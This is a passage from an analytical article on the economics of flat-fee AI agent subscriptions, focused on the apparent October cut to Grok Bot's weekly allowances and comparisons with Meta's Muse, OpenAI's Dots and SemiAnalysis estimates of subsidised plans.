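SpaceX can also sell them a bigger plan. When one person complained on X about the tighter limits, Musk asked whether upgrading would be too expensive, TechSpot reports. But upgrading can increase SpaceX's loss, because Ultra includes 12.5 times as much usage as Premium for less than seven times the price. If Premium's limit were $100 of cost, Ultra's would be $1,250. The user who wants $450 worth of computing would pay $200 on Ultra and cost $450, so SpaceX would lose $250 instead of $70. Upgrading a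 user who wants $150 worth would turn a $70 loss into a $50 profit. In this example, SpaceX gains from moving someone to Ultra only if that person then costs less than $270 a month.

Business seats could help more. A company that buys ten Cursor Teams Premium seats at the launch price of $120 pays $1,200 a month, even if three of the ten people never open Grok Bot. If the other seven cost $100 each to serve, SpaceX has $500 left, though some of that has to pay for use of the code editor.

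Employees may be heavier users than consumers, since their employer pays and they have a full working day of jobs to give their Bots. Businesses will sometimes pay for heavy use if the price is based on usage. ETtoday's *ChatGPT Pro用到極限竟值1.4萬美元* (2026) mentions a company that spent as much as $500 million on Claude in a single month, partly because it lacked proper limits on use. Under a flat fee, the seller would have borne most of that cost.

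### Whether each person is using Grok Bot more

The evidence for rising use is what Musk told analysts on the October earnings call, according to Osmonbekov: "We're seeing users use it more per week, not use it less." He said this was because Grok Bot was becoming more useful.

Musk gave no number, and "use it more" could refer to days, messages, jobs or tokens. A user who switches from one very long chat to a fresh one might cost less to serve, even while sending twice as many short messages. Over a month, though, more work nearly always means more tokens and more machine time, so the claim that cost rises with use is hard to dispute.

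The average cost per weekly user can also rise without the remaining users changing their habits. People who try a Bot once and lose interest drop out of the weekly count, leaving a larger share of heavy users. If half the light users in the original example stopped using Grok Bot, the average would rise from $25 to about $38, even though SpaceX's total cost would fall. SpaceX's profit would rise if those users forgot to cancel, because they would still be paying the flat fee.

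Still, Musk was probably describing a real increase in use per person. The number of weekly users had roughly doubled in a month, and newcomers, who tend to start with small jobs, would normally pull the average down. Routines also accumulate, because one that a user sets up in September keeps running in October alongside any new ones. A rise in use per person would also help explain why Musk complained about the cost 12 days later.

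### How fast costs are falling

The price of a given level of model ability is falling fast. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the lowest price per token for a model that passed at least half of an earlier version of Terminal-Bench fell 41-fold in eight months, halving about every six and a half weeks. If Grok Bot's costs fell as much, a user who cost $40 a month to serve would cost about $1.

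That number is a limited guide because it comes from one benchmark and is the price of a token, not of a finished task. A cheap model that needs three attempts saves less than it seems to. The number is also the price developers pay, which can fall because sellers accept a lower profit.

The bigger problem is that products keep becoming more capable. The 40-step job, for instance, costs about 45% more on Grok 4.7 than on Grok 4.5. Users want the better model and then give it longer jobs. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* attributes the rising cost of serving subscriptions to token use that has grown faster than the cost per token has fallen.

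A company can keep some of the saving by using its best model only for tasks that need it. ETtoday cites a Wall Street Journal report that sending simple tasks to cheaper models can cut AI spending by up to 95%. Lindy, a start-up that sells an AI assistant, moved all its work from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4, an open model from China. Its chief executive says this has saved millions of dollars. Grok Bot can choose among models too, but jobs that use Claude Opus 5.5 could cost SpaceX more.

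Better chips also reduce the electricity and equipment needed for each token. SpaceX gains less from them if it counts the rent it could have charged for the chips as a cost, because a tenant would probably pay more for a faster chip.

The average cost of serving a user rises if use per person grows faster than the cost per task falls. Suppose the cost of a task falls tenfold in a year. If use per person doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold, and the average cost in the example rises from $25 to $40. If use doubles every four months, it grows eightfold, and the average cost falls to $20. A one-month difference in doubling time therefore decides whether the $30 fee covers the average cost. SpaceX has not published how fast use per person is growing or how fast the cost per task is falling.

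### The $200 plan worth $14,000

In June 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every subscription plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding jobs until the weekly limits stopped them. TechSpot reported that, at the prices developers pay, a $200 ChatGPT Pro plan could provide up to $14,000 of use a month and a $200 Claude plan about $8,000. The usual guess had been around $2,000, according to *The Subsidized AGI Economy* (Cuofano, 2026).

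OpenAI spends less than $14,000 a month on such a subscriber, as tbreak points out, because developer prices include a profit. SemiAnalysis assumed that the profit was 75% of the price, Cuofano writes, which would put OpenAI's cost at $3,500, still more than 17 times the fee. With a 50% margin, the cost would be $7,000.

The $14,000 is also a maximum. Few people run long coding jobs until they hit the limit every week, and most subscribers use far less. OpenAI loses money on the plan if the average subscriber uses more than 5.7% of that maximum. ETtoday reports this figure, which is the $200 fee divided by the $3,500 cost. The break-even point is 10% for the $200 Claude plan. It is 11.4% for OpenAI's cheaper Plus and Pro plans, according to TechSpot, and about 20% for Anthropic's cheaper plans. The most expensive plans have the lowest break-even points because they include more usage per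 dollar, as Ultra does at SpaceX.

A very rough estimate of the same kind is possible for Grok Bot. In two days, the user on Cursor's forum used 34% of a weekly allowance, in tokens worth at least $210 at Grok 4.7 prices. The full allowance on a $200 plan would then be worth about $620 a week, or $2,700 a month. With the 75% margin that SemiAnalysis assumed for its rivals, SpaceX would spend around $670 a month to serve a fully used allowance, and it would break even if the average subscriber used 30%. This estimate is based on one person and a guess about the model, and it leaves out the cloud computer and the cost of Cursor itself. If it is even roughly right, Grok Bot's allowance was much less generous than ChatGPT's in June, but SpaceX could still have lost a lot on its heaviest users.

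Such estimates go out of date quickly. Four months after the June test, *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reported the opposite ranking. OpenAI had halved the usage in its $200 plan in the meantime, but this explains only part of the change. The researchers also stress that a plan has no single value, because different models and kinds of work use up the allowance at different rates.

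In the October analysis, Megalaa and colleagues roughly estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of the computing it uses to run its models. By that estimate, Anthropic would earn about a sixth as much per unit of computing from subscribers as from other customers.

They still think heavily subsidised plans can make sense as marketing. They partly credit OpenAI's habit of resetting people's limits for a recent surge in the use of Codex, its coding agent, and say this competition repeatedly forced Anthropic to drop planned cuts to its own subscriptions. SpaceX has the same difficulty. It can improve its margin by tightening Grok Bot's allowance, but users can compare the reduced allowance with what rivals offer.

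### Muse and Dots

Meta has a harder version of the problem, because most people will pay nothing for Muse. By 21 October, Muse had more than 10 million users, and a quarter of them were using it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that Muse used a lot of computing in the short term, but that he expected its computing to become more than ten times as efficient within a year. He thought Muse could be highly profitable within several years if efficiency kept improving quickly (东方财富网, 2026, *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会*).

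In the example, a tenfold gain would cut the average cost from $25 to $2.50, and use could then rise twelvefold before the cost exceeded the fee. But Zuckerberg's number is a forecast about his own product, and Meta hasn't published Muse's current cost. Part of Meta's plan is to build smaller models that perform as well as Muse Wonder, its best model. That is at least consistent with how fast the price of a given ability has been falling.

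Besides relying on efficiency, Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, and to charge people who want more tokens or better models. Its revenue would then rise with at least some kinds of use. More than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200. If Meta took a hypothetical 3%, a $200 purchase would bring in $6, enough to pay for four of the 40-step jobs at Grok 4.7's developer prices, but Meta would earn no such fee for sorting someone's email.

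An analyst asked whether Meta could still build a large audience before trying to make money from it, as it usually does, given how much more Muse costs. Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI* that Zuckerberg said Meta would start earning "somewhat sooner", partly because of the computing bill. Meta can afford to wait longer than most companies, with $63.1 billion in advertising revenue in the third quarter, but it still spent $2.1 billion more cash than it brought in.

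OpenAI's Dots are closer to Grok Bot. They are personal agents that come with a ChatGPT subscription, and each has its own cloud computer. In late September, *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) linked the company's new plans to the cost of offering always-on assistants. On 2 November, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that Dots were "on the compute heavy side" (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). At the time, they were available only on the $100 Pro plan.

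Fry expected costs to fall rapidly. The next day, OpenAI announced that Dots would send some tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model than GPT-6 Astra, which had handled all of them. On 2 December, it made Dots available worldwide on ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), which costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). OpenAI cited improved efficiency (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

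The lowest price for a Dot fell by 80% in a month. The cost of serving it may have fallen by less, since a $20 plan can include much less use than a $100 one, and OpenAI may have been willing to lose money to compete with Muse. SpaceX had also opened Grok Bot to plans at about $20, and the cost of serving it turned out to be too high.

### Early losses or the wrong kind of price

Grok Bot's losses, if it has any, may be a normal stage for a new product. On this optimistic view, SpaceX launched it with expensive models and inefficient software, people found more uses for it than expected, and costs will fall as engineers fix the waste. Some of the fixes are fairly simple, such as using a small model to check an inbox. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly enough to make this plausible, and both Meta and OpenAI are planning on lower costs. On this view, cutting off users in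 October to protect the margin would be a mistake if they left for Muse or Dots just before they became cheap to serve.

On a pessimistic reading, consumers' flat fees can't support an always-on agent. Each saving makes it worthwhile to give a Bot more work, and there is no obvious limit to how much work an owner will want done. The people with the most work to give it are also the most eager to buy a flat-fee plan. Meta's decision to look for transaction fees so early suggests that even a company expecting a tenfold gain in efficiency doesn't want to depend on that gain.

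The optimistic reading seems right for a fixed amount of work, and the pessimistic one for unlimited work. If sorting 50 emails a day costs too much for a $30 plan now, it probably won't for long. But no plausible fall in prices would make unlimited work safe to sell for $30. SpaceX sells an allowance rather than unlimited use, so it can make the fee cover the cost at almost any level of efficiency by reducing the allowance, though the allowance could become too small for an always-on agent to be worth having.

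If falling costs are eliminating the losses, the $30 fee should buy more work from a Bot over time, without new limits each time people find another use for it. If not, SpaceX will have to keep reducing what the fee includes or charge more people by usage.

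## How weekly limits work and how they were tightened

SpaceX appears to have reduced subscribers' weekly allowance in late October. Many subscribers found it running out days early, some overnight. SpaceX hasn't published the size of the allowance, so outsiders can only estimate the cut from users' reports.

### What the allowance measures

Subscribers see the percentage of their allowance they have used, which resets to zero each week. Usage depends on how much work their Bots do, so two people on the same plan can get very different numbers of jobs done before reaching the limit.

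Subscribers don't fully control how fast they use up their allowance. According to a support reply in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, Grok Bot picks the model for each task. A more expensive model may use up more of the allowance.

On the older plans, Grok Bot has its own allowance. One person in *Grok Bot Ultra users*, who paid $300 a month for SuperGrok Heavy, had used 70% of the Bot allowance after two and a half days, but only 6% of the Grok allowance. The shared pool on The X Subscription would have let this person spend the unused Grok allowance on Bots, but a week of heavy coding in Cursor would also leave less for Bots.

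SpaceXSI gives the size of each pool only as a multiple of the Plus pool, so it could cut every pool by the same proportion without changing any published number. If it halved them all, Ultra would still include 50 times as much as Plus.

### What happens at 100%

On an older plan, a Bot stops at 100% until the reset unless on-demand usage is enabled, as it is by default on the older Teams plans. With on-demand usage, the Bot keeps working and Cursor bills the extra, up to a monthly limit that the subscriber sets. A Bot can finish a job it has started even if that takes the bill past the limit. For example, someone with a $50 limit who has spent $49 would owe $54 after a $5 job.

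Subscribers to The X Subscription buy credit in advance instead. They can turn on Auto Top-up, which buys more credit when it runs low, and set a monthly limit on the total. Neither spent credit nor on-demand usage is refundable. Subscribers who don't want to pay more can wait for the reset or invite a friend to Grok Bot, which can earn them an early reset.

Users on the older plans complained that they weren't told when they went from included to paid use. In the forum thread *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, support confirmed that the system was meant to work this way and suggested setting a spending limit. The dashboard also showed on-demand spending on Grok Bot and Cursor as one total, so users couldn't easily tell which product had caused the charges. A limit of $0 prevents on-demand charges, but Grok Bot can still use up credits that come with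 the Cursor plan.

Subscribers with on-demand usage or Auto Top-up turned on may not notice a cut to their allowance until the bill arrives, because their Bots keep running.

### A smaller allowance as a higher price

Suppose that a $30 monthly plan includes 100 short errands a week, or about 433 a month. A subscriber who uses them all pays about 7 cents per errand. If SpaceX halves the allowance and keeps the fee the same, that subscriber's price per errand doubles to about 14 cents.

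Someone who never ran more than 40 errands a week loses nothing, but someone who still wants 100 a week has to buy the other 50. At 12 cents each, the cost of a five-step errand at Grok 4.7's developer prices, the extra errands would add $26 a month and bring the monthly total to $56.

Several other changes can look like a smaller allowance from the subscriber's side:

| Change | What the subscriber notices |
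|---|---|
| Smaller allowance | The same work uses a larger percentage |
| Higher subscription price | The fee rises, and the same work uses the same percentage |
| Slower service | Jobs take longer, and the same work uses the same percentage |
| Faulty meter | The percentage doesn't match the work the Bots did |

The complaints were about allowances running out, not slow Bots, although some reports said Musk had "throttled" Grok Bot, a word that often means slowing a service down. The body of TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* also describes a limit on allowances.

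### From the first complaints to Musk's reply

Some users had been running out of their original allowance since about the start of September, before the October cut. One post in the thread about missing warnings mentions an email Cursor sent that day telling Pro subscribers that their plan now included Grok Bot, so the post dates from late August or September. The $200 subscriber who reached 99% in three days probably also wrote before the cut, since the post describes separate allowances for Grok Bot and Cursor.

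SpaceX was working to lower the cost by then. Musk wrote on 31 August that Grok Bot would get automatic token optimization "soon" but gave no date, according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Is Getting Cheaper* (2026), a company blog post.

Complaints became much more common in the last week of October. TechSpot reported that people who said they never normally reached their limit were now reaching it, even without giving Grok Bot heavy tasks. One user went from 56% to 100% of the limit in an hour, and another said that SpaceX had cut the cap in half. Over the Halloween weekend, some users found that their recorded usage had risen from 50% to 100% without their using Grok Bot at all, according to 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report. These are all individual posts, and people whose allowance lasted as usual had little reason to post.

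Musk replied about the cost of serving Grok Bot on Sunday 1 November, 23 minutes after a user on X asked for a reset, according to *머스크 “그록 봇 서빙 비용, 매출 대비 지속 불가능”* (송, 2026). He gave no figures and didn't say whether there would be a reset. The same day he asked another user whether a higher plan would be too expensive.

Musk wrote that the cost "was" unsustainably high, which is weak evidence that Grok Bot now covers its costs. The past tense suggests that SpaceX had already acted to reduce the cost, most likely by shrinking the allowance. If so, he was describing the cost under the old limits, and SpaceX may have considered the new ones affordable. But people often use the past tense to explain a decision without meaning that the problem has been solved.

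### A cut or a fault in the meter

Musk didn't mention limits in his reply. TechCrunch treated it as confirmation that the sudden jumps were not a glitch, but International Business Times UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026) noted that he hadn't said whether they were caused by a change in limits, an accounting problem or a display error.

A deliberate cut to allowances is much more likely than a metering fault. When a user asked Musk why allowances were running out, he cited the cost of the service, then asked someone else about upgrading. Both responses would be odd if usage were being miscounted.

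The reported percentages are also consistent with a cut to the weekly allowance. The meter shows the week's use divided by the allowance, so halving the allowance midweek doubles the reading. Someone at 50% goes to 100% without using anything more, and someone at 56% goes over the limit. Cursor's documentation describes the same effect when a subscriber moves to a cheaper plan, because use from earlier in the week still counts against the smaller allowance.

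TechRadar reports that the user who ran out four days early normally didn't reach 100% in a week. If they used Grok Bot at their usual steady pace, three days of use now filled an allowance that had previously lasted at least seven. That implies a cut of at least 57%, or a price per unit of use at least 2.3 times as high. One Reddit user estimated that Grok Bot had become three times as expensive, which would mean a cut of two-thirds. These rough estimates could differ because SpaceX may have cut some plans more than others, and because few people use the same amount every week.

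A single cut doesn't explain all the reports. International Business Times UK also reported allowances that "fluctuated", but a single cut can only raise the percentage used. If readings fell again before the reset, that would suggest repeated adjustments or a display error. Some of the overnight jumps may have come from routines that ran while users slept. In *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, one user saw Grok Bot drawing on Cursor credits when the weekly meter was only at 38%. That could have been a billing fault, but support staff wouldn't say without checking the account.

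SpaceX hasn't disclosed how large the cut was, when it took effect, or whether it applied to every plan or only the cheapest. It also hasn't said whether it reduced the allowance or made each job use more of it. The effect on a subscriber would be the same, but if SpaceX made each job use more, it could truthfully say that the allowance was unchanged. The company didn't respond to Osmonbekov's request for comment.

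### The case against the cut

A subscriber who renewed Grok Bot for a month on 25 October paid under the old limits. A week later, if the estimates are right, the same payment bought between a third and a half as much usage. Users on Reddit were angry that nobody had warned them. The only explanation came afterwards, in a reply to one user. Musk didn't discuss the tighter limits in his main feed, where he kept promoting Grok Bot as a way to buy presents, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск обмежує ліміти Grok Bot* (2026).

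The timing made the tighter limits worse, because on 12 October SpaceXSI had told existing subscribers that nothing would change for them and promised new customers more usage per dollar than the old plans gave. If SpaceX cut old and new plans by the same proportion, the new plans would still give more usage per dollar, but someone who bought one because of that promise would have good reason to feel misled.

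Many users called the change an "indirect rug pull". In cryptocurrency, a rug pull is when a project's promoters attract buyers and then disappear with the money. The comparison is exaggerated, because SpaceX kept providing the service, but it reflects part of the complaint, which was that people had spent weeks setting up Bots and routines under an allowance that SpaceX then cut.

There was some precedent for this at SpaceX's AI division. According to Basenor, Musk promised in May to raise the limits on generating images and videos with Grok, but by late June paying users were reporting lower ones. Basenor is the only source for this account, and the company hasn't confirmed it.

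### The case for rationing

SpaceX hasn't published a defence beyond Musk's reply, but it could make a reasonable one. Serving very heavy users at a loss takes GPUs away from other subscribers and paying tenants. A higher fee would also affect light users, whereas a lower limit affects only those who reach it, and they can still buy more use. SpaceX also never promised a fixed number of tokens or jobs, and people who pay by the month can cancel.

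This is a good argument for limits, and even for tightening them, but it's weaker if the cut also affected many moderate users, as the complaints suggest. It also doesn't explain the lack of notice. SpaceX had been serving Grok Bot under the old limits for nearly three months. Another month would have cost it money, but the weekly allowance would have limited how much anyone could use before the change. A week's warning would have cost less and given people time to pause a routine or turn off on-demand usage.

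### Changes at other companies in the same week

Three other large sellers of AI subscriptions changed or discussed how they charge in the days before Musk's reply, according to 송, who cites the business site FourWeekMBA.

OpenAI's change is the closest to SpaceX's. On 31 October it announced that, from December, subscribers on its Plus, Pro and Business plans would have a single token allowance for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Anyone who reached the limit would have to wait, upgrade or buy credits. The combined allowance is much like the shared pool on The X Subscription, but OpenAI gave its customers at least a month's notice.

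On 30 October, Anthropic renamed its $200 Max 20x plan Ultra and removed the limit on use within any five hours for verified accounts. The weekly limit stayed the same, so verified subscribers could use their allowance faster but didn't get more of it.

Microsoft was moving business customers towards paying for what they use. On 28 October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's business model was expanding from per-seat subscriptions to charges based on consumption. The number of customers paying by usage for credits in Copilot, its AI assistant, had grown by more than 75% during the quarter.

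About 74 minutes after Musk's reply, Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, warned people enjoying subsidised AI subscriptions to prepare for a rug pull. He didn't name a company. Replit sells AI tools itself, so he isn't neutral, but the other changes support his broader point that sellers were tying charges more closely to usage.

### Lawsuits over reduced service

In June 2026 a subscriber filed a proposed class action against Anthropic in a federal court in northern California. Hoodline's *SF AI Darling Anthropic Slammed With Class Action Over 'Max' Hype* (2026) reports the subscriber's allegation that the $100 Max 5x and $200 Max 20x plans provide far less usage than their names advertise. Anthropic had emailed subscribers their expected weekly allowances in July 2025, and the complaint describes these as "far below the advertised amount of usage", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic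 Accused of Misleading Users Over Soaring AI Costs in New Lawsuit*.

The case matters for SpaceX because SpaceXSI also sells its plans as multiples of a smaller one. A subscriber could bring a similar claim if Ultra included much less than 50 times as much as Plus. But cutting every plan by the same proportion would not support that claim, because the multiples would still be correct. A complaint about the October cut would have to rely on something else, such as the lack of notice or the promise that nothing would change for existing subscribers.

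Customers have trouble proving how much a plan includes when the seller doesn't publish a fixed amount. According to PYMNTS's *Claude Max Customer Sues Anthropic Over Usage Limits*, heavy users of Anthropic's $200 plan could get computing worth $600 to $1,500 at developer prices. SemiAnalysis tested the limits that same month and arrived at about $8,000.

TechSpot has also reported on a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI alleging that an "AI slowdown" harms subscribers and breaks antitrust law. TechSpot had linked to that story by 2 November, so the suit probably came before most of the complaints about Grok Bot's allowance.

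### After 1 November

SpaceX kept widening access after the complaints. In *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, published on 8 November, Parvez (2026) described a "jumble" of plans that people had to sort through before using Grok Bot. Adding subscribers while tightening limits makes sense if the new limits keep the cost of serving the average user below the subscription fee, or if SpaceX expected costs to fall soon.

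SpaceXSI announced lower resource use with version 1.0 but didn't say how much lower. This could be the token optimization that Musk had promised in August. If SpaceX passes the saving on to subscribers, each job will use less of their allowance and they will get back some of what they lost. A job would have to use half the resources it did before to make up for a halved allowance, and a third to make up for a threefold price rise.
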